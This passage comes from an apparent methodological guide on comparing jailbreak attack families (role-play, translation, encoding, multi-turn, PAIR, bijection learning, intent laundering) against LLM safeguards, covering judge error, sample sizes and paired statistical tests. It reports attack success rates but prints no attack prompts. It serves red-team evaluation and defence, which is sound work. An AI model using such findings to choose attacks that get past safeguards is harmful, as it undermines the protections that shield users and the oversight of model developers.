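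An evaluation needs a rule for counting attacks that combine categories. Giarrusso and colleagues gave most conversations several labels, so the counts for the seven families add up to 2,296, although there were 1,364 conversations. A conversation that combines role-play with goal conflict counts towards both families, and if it succeeds, it raises both success rates. This can make the families look more alike than they are, and it violates the independence that a simple comparison of the rates requires.

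The cleanest solution is to base the main comparison on attacks that use a single technique and report combinations separately, but this may leave few attacks to compare. In the student data, the technique that most often appeared alone did so in only 51 conversations. If combinations are too common to leave out, the tester can make each common combination a category, or assign each attack to one family by a fixed rule, such as choosing the technique that takes up most of the prompt.

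Small decisions about which category an attack belongs in can change a ranking. Giarrusso and colleagues put 51 conversations that relied mainly on computer-generated trigger phrases in a separate category called automatic attacks, and 12 of them succeeded. Their definition of encoding and obfuscation also covers such phrases. If they had put the 51 conversations there, and none already carried that label, that category's success rate would have risen from 9.4% to 13.2%, and it would have moved from last place to fourth.

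### Categories suggested by the results

Sometimes a tester notices a pattern only after the attacks have run. Suppose eight of 200 role-play prompts succeeded on the safeguarded model, and the tester reads those eight and sees that six are set in a hospital. Only 30 of the 200 prompts have that setting, so the success rate is 20% for hospital prompts and about 1% for the rest. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

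That p-value is misleading. It is the probability that chance would put at least six of the eight successes into a category chosen in advance, but the tester chose this one because the successes were in it. Any eight prompts have many features, such as setting, length, tone and main character, and one of them will often be unusually common by chance. A later section explains how to correct for the number of comparisons, but the correction requires a list of features written in advance. Without that list, nobody knows how many features the tester might have noticed.

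A similar problem arises when a reader compares the highest and lowest rates in a published table. In the student data, data poisoning succeeded in 34 of 198 conversations (17.2%) and encoding in 13 of 139 (9.4%). A standard test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.04, but these two families are the furthest apart of the 21 possible pairs. A test of whether all seven families have equal rates gives a p-value of about 0.24. Both p-values are rough because the tests ignore that families overlap and that each student contributed many conversations. The spread in rates is therefore weak evidence that the families differ at all.

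Giarrusso and colleagues also refined their taxonomy using patterns they saw in the conversations they later analysed. This does little harm if they looked only at the prompts, but it could distort the success rates if they also looked at which attacks had worked.

A held-out split lets the tester follow up a pattern without this bias. Before looking at any results, the tester randomly divides the base requests into two halves. The tester searches the first half for patterns, writes down an exact definition of any new category, and then tests it on the second half, which played no part in choosing it. If the safeguards really are weaker on hospital prompts, attacks in the second half might succeed on 3 of the 15 hospital prompts and 1 of the other 85, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. This p-value is valid provided the tester checks only one category. If the pattern was a coincidence,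 it will probably not reappear. However, only half the data is left for the final test, so the tester could easily miss a smaller effect.

The tester has to split the prompts by base request. Rerunning the same requests would not be enough, because some may succeed on every attempt. The six hospital prompts would then succeed again and appear to confirm a category that the tester had built around them.

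Tuning an attack creates the same difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish "in-sample" success rates, measured on the requests used to develop an attack, from "transfer" rates, measured on new ones. If the tester adjusts the role-play prompts until they work on the test requests but takes the translation prompts from a published list, role-play has an unfair advantage. The tester should develop both sets of prompts on one half of the requests and compare them on the other.

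### Variation within a family

Even a well-defined family contains many possible attacks. A role-play prompt can use different characters and settings, and the tester's 4% describes only the versions in the test. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes two measures of how much the choice of version matters. The variant sensitivity measure compares the best version with the average:

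variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all versions succeed equally often and approaches 1 if the best version succeeds far more often than average. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds.

The researchers ran two attacks on small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. In the first attack, PAIR, another model rewrites the prompt in response to the target's answers. The researchers tried three styles of instruction for this model, each with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. In the second attack, bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target a private code during the conversation. They tried this attack with 36 settings.

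| Attack and target | Versions | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, bijection learning has a higher success rate than PAIR if the tester compares the best version of each, but a clearly lower one if the tester compares averages. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 81% across individual settings, so a single rate for the family would be very uninformative.

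Both measures depend on which versions the tester includes. Adding nine useless versions of PAIR would halve its mean to about 20% and raise its variant sensitivity from 0.425 to 0.71 without changing the attack itself. Union coverage cannot fall as the tester adds versions, and each version is another attempt at the same request.

Extra attempts could explain the whole gap between the best PAIR style and the union of all three, though the paper treats it as evidence that different styles break different requests. After three rounds, the three styles succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests. If they succeeded independently, at least one would be expected to work on 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or about 93% of the requests. The actual figure was 88%, so the successes overlapped slightly more than they would if the styles were independent. Running the best style three times would be a fairer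 comparison, because it would show how much extra attempts contribute on their own.

The tester should compare families using the same number of versions for each, and try each version equally often. The tester can then report the mean, the best and the union for every family. If versions within a family differ more than the families do, the tester should say so or divide the family. If the results suggested the division, the tester should check it on the held-out half.

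### Checking that the base requests are harmful

An answer to each base request should count as harmful help. If the requests are actually harmless, careful categories are of little use. Test developers use the term content validity for how well a test's items represent what the test is supposed to measure, and here the items are the base requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined this in the question set that Chu and colleagues had built. Two people had reviewed every question to confirm that it broke a rule in a combined version of five companies' usage policies. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks on political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such use. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political questions with OpenAI's policy and found one that would clearly break it if answered, seven that were borderline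 and two that were clearly harmless. Many of the questions asked whether the model could do something forbidden instead of asking it to do so, and a truthful "yes" may harm nobody. OpenAI's policy was only one of the five, which may explain some of the disagreement but does not explain why harmless questions passed the review.

Harmless requests can also create a false difference between attack families. Suppose someone adds 20 harmless questions to the 200 invented requests, and both models answer all 20 whether the tester uses role-play or translation. Role-play now has 180 successes on the undefended model and 28 on the safeguarded one, so relative protection falls from 95% to 84%. Translation has 100 and 28 successes, so its relative protection falls from 90% to 72%. The gap between the families grows from 5 points to 12, although the safeguard hasn't changed. A tester can look for such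 questions by sending every base request to the safeguarded model in plain form, and should reread any that it answers.

Requests can also be too obviously harmful. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, rely heavily on words that openly signal bad intent. When they removed these cues while trying to keep each request's purpose and details, the average success rate across ten models rose from about 4% to 88% for AdvBench and from about 11% to 79% for HarmBench. The exact size of the increase depends on whether the reworded requests still sought the same harm, but an increase this large suggests that many of the original refusals were responses to the wording.

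Words that openly signal bad intent affect the results for some attack families more than others. Encoding hides these words and translation replaces them, while role-play may leave them in place. If a safeguard reacts mainly to these words, encoding and translation will look like powerful attacks on a test set full of them, even if a plain English request without them would have worked just as well. To check for this, the tester can include two plain versions of some base requests, one with these words and one without.

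The same study found many near-copies among AdvBench's 520 requests. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% matched at least one other request. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large set of school mathematics problems. Near-copies are likely to succeed or fail together, so they add little independent information, much like repeated attempts at one request. They can also spoil a held-out split, because a request in the second half may be almost identical to one in the first. The tester should therefore group similar requests before dividing them and keep each group in one half.

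## Collecting and scoring attempts so that families can be compared

Even with clear categories and suitable base requests, a tester can create a false difference between attack families by giving one family easier requests or more attempts than another, or by using a judge that makes more mistakes on one family's responses.

### Running every request through every family

In a crossed design, the tester puts every base request through every attack family on every model. The invented data set has this design. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an October 2026 study of eight attacks on three small open-weight models, also used the same 50 requests throughout.

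Using different requests for each family can create a false gap even when the topics match. Requests on the same topic vary in difficulty, and people who write requests with a particular attack in mind may choose ones that suit it. Assigning requests to families at random removes that bias, but chance can still produce a gap. Suppose two families would each succeed on the same 16 of 400 requests. If the tester splits the requests at random, 200 to each family, then about one time in five one family will get at least 11 of those 16, for a success rate of at least 5.5% against at most 2.5% for the other. If the tester uses all 400 requests with both families, their success rates will be equal.

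A crossed design can break down during the test. If a translation tool rejects 30 of the 200 requests, the tester should leave those 30 out of the main comparison for every family and report how many there were. The rejected requests may be the most openly harmful ones, and dropping them from translation alone would then leave that family with milder requests than the others. Running the families in a mixed order, rather than one after another, also helps. If a company updates a hosted model partway through the test, the effect could otherwise look like a difference between families.

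### Equal effort and fixed settings

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the number of attempts can affect measured success rates. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and an attack that wraps it in layers of fiction on 32%. But the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 responses per request, while the fiction attack got one. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses per request, the fiction attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

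Both gaps are larger than chance would readily produce with 50 requests, but the researchers ran the complete experiment only once. The limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal, because they also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points. The attacks also still used different amounts of computation, since rewriting takes extra model calls to produce each new prompt. Whichever measure of effort the tester holds constant, it helps to record the others and, if possible, to report results at several levels of effort.

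The tester should also send each base request unchanged, with as many attempts per request as the attacks get. When the researchers sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests once, the judge found no harmful answers. When they sent each one 100 times, the same judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An attack that succeeded on 50% of the requests with 100 attempts each would therefore have done no better than repeating the plain requests.

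Sampling settings should be the same for every family. The most important is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of 49 settings. The average success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests but raised others from almost no chance to a small one. If a tester ran role-play at a high temperature and translation at a low one, the two could look equal on single attempts and very different on best-of-K. The deployed product's sampling settings, system prompt and limit on response length are usually the best choice.

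For each attempt, the log should include the base request, the attack family and version, the full prompt, the model version and settings, the full response and the judge's score. It should also include failed calls and retries. If the responses are saved, a tester can score the same responses with a second judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the available logs lacked the detail they needed.

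### How many requests

A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. If two families have true success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of requests needed in each family is

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of a is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold, and the value of b is 0.84 for 80% power. To tell 4% from 8%, the tester needs 7.85 × 0.112 / 0.0016, or about 550 requests per family.

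Four families make six pairs, and a tester who applies a 5% threshold to each pair has a much higher chance of at least one false alarm than with a single pair. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by six. This raises the critical value a to 2.64 and the number of requests to about 850.

With 200 requests, the invented test would detect a true difference between rates of 4% and 8% about 39% of the time. It would detect a difference between 4% and 14%, the rates for role-play and multi-turn, about 94% of the time. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 4% versus 6%, takes about 1,860 requests per family.

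Relative protection needs a separate calculation because its uncertainty comes from two models. If s and u are the success rates on the safeguarded and undefended models, the variance of the logarithm of s/u is approximately (1 − s)/(ns) + (1 − u)/(nu). By this approximation, distinguishing 95% relative protection for role-play from 90% for translation takes about 810 requests per family on each model. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the safeguarded model, where successes are rare.

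These figures treat all attempts as independent. In a crossed design, a request that is easy for one family is often easy for another, and tests for paired data can use this to manage with fewer requests. Repeating the same requests helps less than adding new ones. If the tester makes m attempts at each of n requests, and two attempts at one request have a correlation of r, the results carry about as much information as this many independent attempts:

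effective number = n × m / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With 200 requests, five attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same request, the 1,000 attempts give about as much information as 333 independent ones. A tester who wants to estimate a one-shot rate should therefore use most of the attempts on new requests, and repeat requests only enough to see whether the same ones keep succeeding.

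### What a judge's mistakes do to a success rate

Let α be the share of attempts that truly succeed. The judge flags some of these as successes, and that proportion is its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly flags some of the failures, and that proportion is its false positive rate (FPR). The success rate that the tester can expect to see is the sum of the two kinds of flagged response:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

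Suppose role-play and translation both have a true success rate of 4% on the safeguarded model, and the judge catches 90% of true successes in both. It wrongly flags 1% of failed role-play attempts as successes but 6% of failed translation attempts, perhaps because awkward translations are harder to judge. Out of 1,000 role-play attempts, 40 succeed. The judge flags 36 of them and about 10 of the 960 failures, so the reported rate is 4.6%. Out of 1,000 translation attempts, it also flags 36 successes but about 58 failures, so the reported rate is 9.4%.

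More data would make this mistake more convincing. With 550 requests per family, a standard test of 4.6% against 9.4% gives a p-value of about 0.002. Comparing with the undefended model does not correct the mistake either. If the judge has the same error rates on that model, the reported undefended rates are 72.2% for role-play and 39.6% for translation. Relative protection is then measured as 94% for role-play and 76% for translation, when the true figures are 95% and 90%.

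Equal overall accuracy does not guarantee a fair comparison. If the true success rate is 4%, a judge that never flags anything is right 96% of the time and gives a measured success rate of 0%. A judge that catches every success but wrongly flags about 4.2% of failures is also right 96% of the time, but gives a measured rate of 8%. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each of two systems truly succeed half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other.

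Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found this kind of distortion in a test of whether models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. An automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.916, which is high for a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of putting the question. Each of those rates rests on only 20 to 38 responses, and the variation could be chance (p = 0.11). A comparison on 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence. The scorer gave a difference of 9.3 percentage points between two prompts, while a reference judge gave 2.3, so the scorer overstated it by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The reference judge was itself a language model, so neither figure is certain to match human judgment.

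Errors are also uneven in tests of harmful requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares an automated judge with human labels on 600 responses and finds 89.0% agreement. The judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones. Its miss rate was 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If half of all attacks succeeded in both subjects, this judge would report success rates of about 34% for biology and 45% for cybersecurity. Missed successes matter most when attacks often succeed, as on an undefended model, while false alarms matter most on a well-protected model, where nearly every response is a failed attack that the judge could wrongly flag.

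False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes. If a request counts as broken when any one of 50 attempts is marked a success, and the judge's mistakes are independent, about 39.5% of requests will count as broken even if every attempt fails.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

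If the tester knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula gives the true success rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For role-play this is (0.0456 − 0.01) / 0.89, and for translation it is (0.0936 − 0.06) / 0.84, both of which equal 4%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on measuring how common a condition is with an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

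The tester has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each attack family. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of human labels across models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. Reusing one set across families makes the same assumption. If the tester averaged the two false positive rates in the example and used 3.5% for both families, the corrected rates would be 1.2% for role-play and 6.8% for translation. The false gap would grow from 4.8 points to 5.5.

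The number of human labels needed depends mainly on the false positive rate (FPR). An error in the estimated FPR shifts the corrected success rate by about (1 − α) / (TPR − FPR) times as much. To keep the resulting uncertainty within ±2 points, the tester needs human labels on about 110 failed role-play attempts but about 700 failed translation attempts. With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, one estimate of how often the judge correctly recognised an error was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

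Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the attack results. Apart from small adjustments, it uses this variance:

variance of α = [ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here n is the number of attempts, m₀ the number of human-labelled failures and m₁ the number of human-labelled successes. The table applies the correction formula to 550 attempts per family and also shows two ways of using human labels without it. Each figure is the margin on either side of the estimated 4%, in percentage points.

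| Method | Role-play | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| A judge that makes no mistakes | ±1.6 | ±1.6 |
| Corrected rate, with the judge's error rates known exactly | ±2.0 | ±2.9 |
| Corrected rate, with error rates estimated from 250 separate random responses | ±2.5 | ±4.6 |
| Human labels on 250 random responses, with no automated judge | ±2.4 | ±2.4 |
| Human labels on every flagged response and a random sample of the rest, 250 in all | ±1.7 | ±1.8 |

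For translation, the correction is worse than using the 250 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues also found that whether an automated judge improves on human labels depends on its error rates and the true success rate.

The last method in the table, double sampling, makes better use of the same labels. The judge flags about 51 of the 550 translation attempts, and people read all of them. They then read a random 199 of the other 499 to estimate how many successes the judge missed. The tester adds the confirmed successes to the estimated missed ones and divides by 550. These margins are rough because missed successes are so rare. Even if people find none in the 199, about 1.5% of the 499, or seven attempts, could still be successes.

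The readers' sample of unflagged responses has to be random. In Crayton's study, 67% of the scorer's positive verdicts for one prompt were correct in a sample chosen to include difficult cases, compared with 96% in a representative sample. Readers should not see the automated verdict, because *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* warns that it can bias their labels towards it. They also should not be told which family produced a response, though the response itself may reveal it.

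When an audit is small, reading all the responses being compared may work better than correcting their scores. Crayton estimated error rates from 48 responses per prompt and used them to correct the difference between two prompts. The 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, which is too wide to be useful. When the reference judge labeled all 300 matched cases directly, the interval was 2.1 to 11.8 points. A tester with 200 responses per family on the safeguarded model may be able to have people read them all.

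The rate on the undefended model can be measured less precisely. If translation's undefended rate of 40% were wrong by 6 points, its relative protection of 90% would change by less than 2 points.

The variance formula above also assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same request are not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a method that a tester can adapt. The tester draws base requests at random with replacement, keeping all the attempts at each request together, and calculates a new observed success rate. The tester then draws new values for the judge's error rates from their margins of uncertainty and uses them to correct the success rate. After repeating this process 10,000 times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

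### How much the choice of judge matters

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* applied three kinds of judge to its eight attacks. The simplest counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third was a language model that scored answers on how specific and convincing they were and gave refusals a zero. The table gives average success rates across the three target models for four of the attacks.

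| Attack | Refusal-phrase check | Trained classifier | Content judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Automated rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Layers of fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The refusal-phrase check ranked translation first of the eight attacks, while the content judge ranked it last. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which avoids a refusal but doesn't help an attacker. The classifier reported far more successes than the content judge for translation but far fewer for persuasion, so the scoring methods can't simply be ordered from lenient to strict.

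The judges also disagreed about the 100 responses collected for each unchanged request. The refusal-phrase check counted 100% of the requests as broken, the classifier 80% and the content judge 50%. One researcher read the responses and informally estimated the figure at about 42%. The researchers did not check the judges against independent human labels, and two of the attacks used the same model as the content judge to write or select prompts. The study therefore shows that a ranking can depend heavily on the judge, but it does not establish which ranking is right.

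*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) changed only the language model used as the judge and kept its instructions the same. The reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. Some of that range may come from differences in the attack between runs, because each figure came from a separate run in which the judging model also guided the search. The judging models were also fairly small.

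Their tests on human-labelled responses help explain why errors differ between attack families. A judge that answered only yes or no made no mistakes on incoherent responses, but on average it missed 62% of the substantive answers to harmful requests. A check for refusals at the start of a response counted every incoherent response as a success. If encoding tends to produce garbled text and role-play tends to produce full answers, the first judge will undercount successes for role-play and the second will overcount them for encoding. Davis and colleagues propose a method in which a model reads only the response and works out what request it would answer. This narrowed the range for the same attack from 82 points to 12, but it also missed many real successes.

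*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of the judges rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave all five the same one so that differences in their results would come from their methods. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then scores how specific and convincing the answer is, came second, at 89.5% and 93.0%.

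Accuracy can also mislead on the second set, where only 73 of the 330 responses were successful attacks. A judge that called every response a failure would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the responses it flagged as successes were failures. Even JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of failures in the first set and 3.9% in the second. If the true success rate were 4%, a false positive rate of 5.8% would add about 5.6 percentage points to the measured rate, so false successes would outnumber real ones.

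Both sets are in English, and each came from researchers who had also designed one of the six judges. JADES did best on both sets, including the one its designers did not build, which is some reassurance. But Mu reports error rates only for each set as a whole, not for each attack family. The comparison can help a tester choose a judge, but the tester still has to check that judge on each family in the test.

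### Separating refusal from failure to understand

An attack can fail because the model recognised the request as harmful and refused it, or because the model did not understand the request. A refusal-phrase check can count misunderstandings as successes for the attacker, as it did with the translated requests. A content judge correctly counts them as failures, but the tester may then wrongly credit the safeguards for them. The judge should therefore sort responses into at least three groups: harmful help, refusals, and misunderstandings.

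In the invented data, 160 of the 200 encoded requests fail on the undefended model. Suppose neither model understood those 160. The safeguarded model then understood the other 40, refused 30 of them and gave harmful help on 10. Attacks on it therefore succeeded for 5% of all encoded requests but 25% of those it understood. If it understood every role-play request, the role-play success rate is 4% by either measure, so the two families differ much more than their overall rates suggest. Relative protection against encoding is 75% by either measure, because counting only the understood requests removes the same 160 from both models' totals. That would no longer hold if refusal training had also changed how well the model decodes text.

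*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) uses three labels of this kind: safe, unsafe and invalid. GPT-4o judged a small Llama 3 model's responses to harmful requests. In English, 9 of 314 responses were unsafe and none were invalid. In Swahili, 129 of 311 were unsafe and 94 were invalid. Unsafe responses were 41% of the Swahili total, or 59% after removing the invalid ones. Reporting only the first figure would understate how often the model responded unsafely to requests it could answer.

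The third label can be wrong too. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled 71 of the Swahili responses invalid instead of 94, which lowers the 59% to 55%. A model may also refuse a text because it cannot read it, and a short refusal in English doesn't show whether it understood. The tester should therefore report the counts for all three labels and the rate over all attempts, and have people check the labels separately for each family. The tester can then check the model's understanding more directly by sending harmless requests in the same disguises.

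## Testing for differences between attack families

In the invented data set, role-play and translation attacks each succeeded against the safeguarded model on 8 of the 200 base requests, encoding on 10 and multi-turn on 28. A tester could ask whether the success rates differ across attack families by more than chance would explain, or whether the safeguard's relative protection differs by more than chance would explain. These questions need different tests, and both tests should account for every family using the same requests.

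The calculations below assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that, in simulations, tests applied directly to an AI judge's scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. For yes/no verdicts, closer agreement lowers the risk but does not remove it. The paper recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels on a random sample of responses to estimate the judge's errors and adjust the test for them. If people have judged every response, the tests below need no such adjustment.

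### Comparing success rates

Pearson's chi-square test starts from the null hypothesis that all four families have the same success rate on the safeguarded model. The best estimate of that shared rate is 54 successes in 800 attempts, or 6.75%, so the tester would expect 13.5 successes and 186.5 failures in each family. The test adds up how far the eight observed counts are from the expected ones:

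χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The total is 22.5. The degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of families, so four families give three. The p-value is about 0.00005, which makes chance a very poor explanation for the differences.

Breaking the chi-square total down by family shows which one is responsible for the result. Multi-turn attacks contribute about 74% of the total. A test of the other three families alone gives a chi-square of 0.3 on two degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.85.

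The p-value comes from an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts fall below about five. With 40 requests per family and the same success rates, each family would have only 2.7 expected successes. An exact test avoids the approximation by listing every table with the same row and column totals, then adding the probabilities of those no more likely than the observed one. This is called Fisher's exact test for two families and the Fisher–Freeman–Halton test for more than two.

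### Comparing relative protection

To compare relative protection, the null hypothesis is that s/u, the safeguarded success rate divided by the undefended one, is the same in every family. The tester takes the logarithm of each ratio and calculates its variance with the formula used earlier to plan the sample size. Each family then gets a weight w equal to one divided by its variance, so that precise estimates count for more. The test statistic is

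Q = Σ w × (log ratio − weighted mean of the log ratios)²

| Attack family | s/u | Log ratio | Variance | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.121 | 10.3 |
| Translation | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.128 | 1.4 |
| Encoding | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.115 | 2.1 |
| Multi-turn | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.033 | 2.2 |

The weighted mean is −1.88, which is equivalent to 85% relative protection. Q is about 16.0 on three degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.001.

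Both tests find a difference, but the chi-square result comes mostly from the high success rate of multi-turn attacks, while the Q result comes mostly from the unusually strong protection against role-play. Without role-play, Q falls to 3.9 on two degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.14. Encoding has the weakest relative protection but adds little to Q because its estimate rests on only 10 successful attacks with safeguards and 40 without. The overall result (p = 0.001) is therefore evidence that the families differ, but not that encoding is the weak one.

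The test can't be computed if a family has no successes on the safeguarded model, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Testers often add 0.5 to each count of successes and failures, but the result then depends partly on that adjustment.

### Allowing for shared requests

Both tests treat the families' results as independent, but the families were tested on the same 200 requests. Suppose encoding and multi-turn attacks both succeeded on 6 requests, encoding alone on 4, and multi-turn alone on 22. Multi-turn attacks then succeeded on 60% of the requests where encoding succeeded, but on only 12% of the rest. If the results were independent, both families would succeed on about 1.4 of the same requests on average, instead of 6.

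Real tests can show much stronger dependence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* analysed attacks on a model behind different safeguards and found that the choice of harmful request accounted for 69% of the variance, on the log-odds scale, in whether an attempt succeeded.

McNemar's test allows for this dependence by using only the requests on which two families had different results. Under the null hypothesis, a request that only one family broke is equally likely to be one that only encoding broke or one that only multi-turn broke. If b and c are the two counts,

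McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 4)² / 26 = 12.5

The paired test gives a p-value of about 0.0004. An unpaired chi-square test of 10 successes against 28 gives a statistic of 9.4 and a p-value of about 0.002. The paired test gives stronger evidence because it removes variation in how easy the requests are, which affects both families alike. If multi-turn had succeeded on all 10 requests on which encoding succeeded, the paired statistic would have been 18.

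Sharing requests between families therefore tends to make an unpaired test too cautious. Repeating a request within one family has the opposite effect.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows how much pairing can matter. It compares two versions of the same 100 prompts. In one comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rates were 52% and 28%, and an exact McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.000003. An unpaired test on the same totals would give about 0.0005. In another comparison, neither version ever succeeded, so there were no differing pairs to test.

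The exact version treats each differing pair as a fair coin toss. In the invented data, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 in 26 tosses is about 0.0005. Such exact tests tend to be slightly too cautious. For yes/no results on 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives about 0.0003 here.

The tester should also report the size of the difference. Arawjo's simulations support using the Bonett–Price interval for paired yes/no data. This method adds one to each of the two counts of requests whose paired results differ, and two to the total number of requests, before applying a standard formula. For the invented data, the interval is about 4 to 14 percentage points.

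Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to more than two families. It shares a letter with the statistic for relative protection but is a different test. If k is the number of families, G is the number of successes in a family and L is the number of families that broke a given request,

Cochran's Q = (k − 1) × [k × ΣG² − (ΣG)²] / [k × ΣL − ΣL²]

Suppose 26 of the requests were broken by exactly one family, 8 by two, 4 by three and the other 162 by none. Then ΣG² is 1,012, ΣL is 54 and ΣL² is 94. Cochran's Q is 3 × (4,048 − 2,916) / (216 − 94), or 27.8, compared with 22.5 for the chi-square test that ignored the pairing. Cochran's test requires a single verdict for each request in each family, so a tester who made several attempts has to combine their results first.

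The test of relative protection can also account for shared requests. As in the interval for corrected success rates, the tester resamples whole requests, keeping each request's eight results (four families on two models) together. The spread of the resampled log ratios and the correlations between them then replace the variance formula. Arawjo advises against using this method to compute intervals with fewer than 100 items, and 200 requests may also be too few here because two of the families have only eight safeguarded successes.

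### Permutation tests

A permutation test calculates a p-value by shuffling labels, which assumes exchangeability. *Reward Auditor* (2025) explains this assumption for a test of how changes to a prompt affect a model's scores. If the changes have no effect, the labels "original" and "perturbed" are arbitrary, so swapping them should make no systematic difference.

In the invented data, the tester shuffles each request's four results among the four families and recalculates Cochran's Q. After 9,999 shuffles, the tester counts those in which Q was at least 27.8, adds one, and divides by 10,000 to get the p-value, which can be no smaller than 0.0001. The results have to be shuffled within each request because requests differ in difficulty.

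Shuffling family labels cannot test for equal relative protection. Even if the safeguard stopped the same share of attacks in every family, the families would still differ on the undefended model, where role-play succeeds on 80% of requests and encoding on 20%. The labels would therefore not be interchangeable, and a very small p-value would not be evidence against equal relative protection.

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) applies permutation tests to five jailbreak filters. The test compares a filter's score for a prompt with its scores for harmless rewordings of that prompt. If a harmless prompt and its rewordings are exchangeable, the prompt's score is equally likely to have any rank among them. With nine rewordings, a rule that flags a prompt only when its score is the highest of the ten would therefore flag a harmless prompt at most 10% of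 the time, whatever the filter.

At their default settings, the five filters flagged 5% to 92% of the rewordings of 150 harmless prompts and detected 36% to 100% of jailbreaks. With a separate threshold for each prompt, they flagged 11% to 23% of the harmless rewordings and detected 10% to 42% of jailbreaks. Four of the five detected only 10% to 14% of jailbreaks, no better than the rate of false alarms.

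Punjabi describes the control of false alarms as exact if the prompts are exchangeable, but the results cast some doubt on that assumption. Exchangeable prompts would produce p-values spread evenly over their possible values, and the observed p-values were clearly uneven for all five filters. Ties between scores may partly explain this. The rewordings may also differ systematically from the originals, for example by being more formal, in which case the guarantee does not hold. A tester who compares human-written attacks with machine-written variations faces the same risk.

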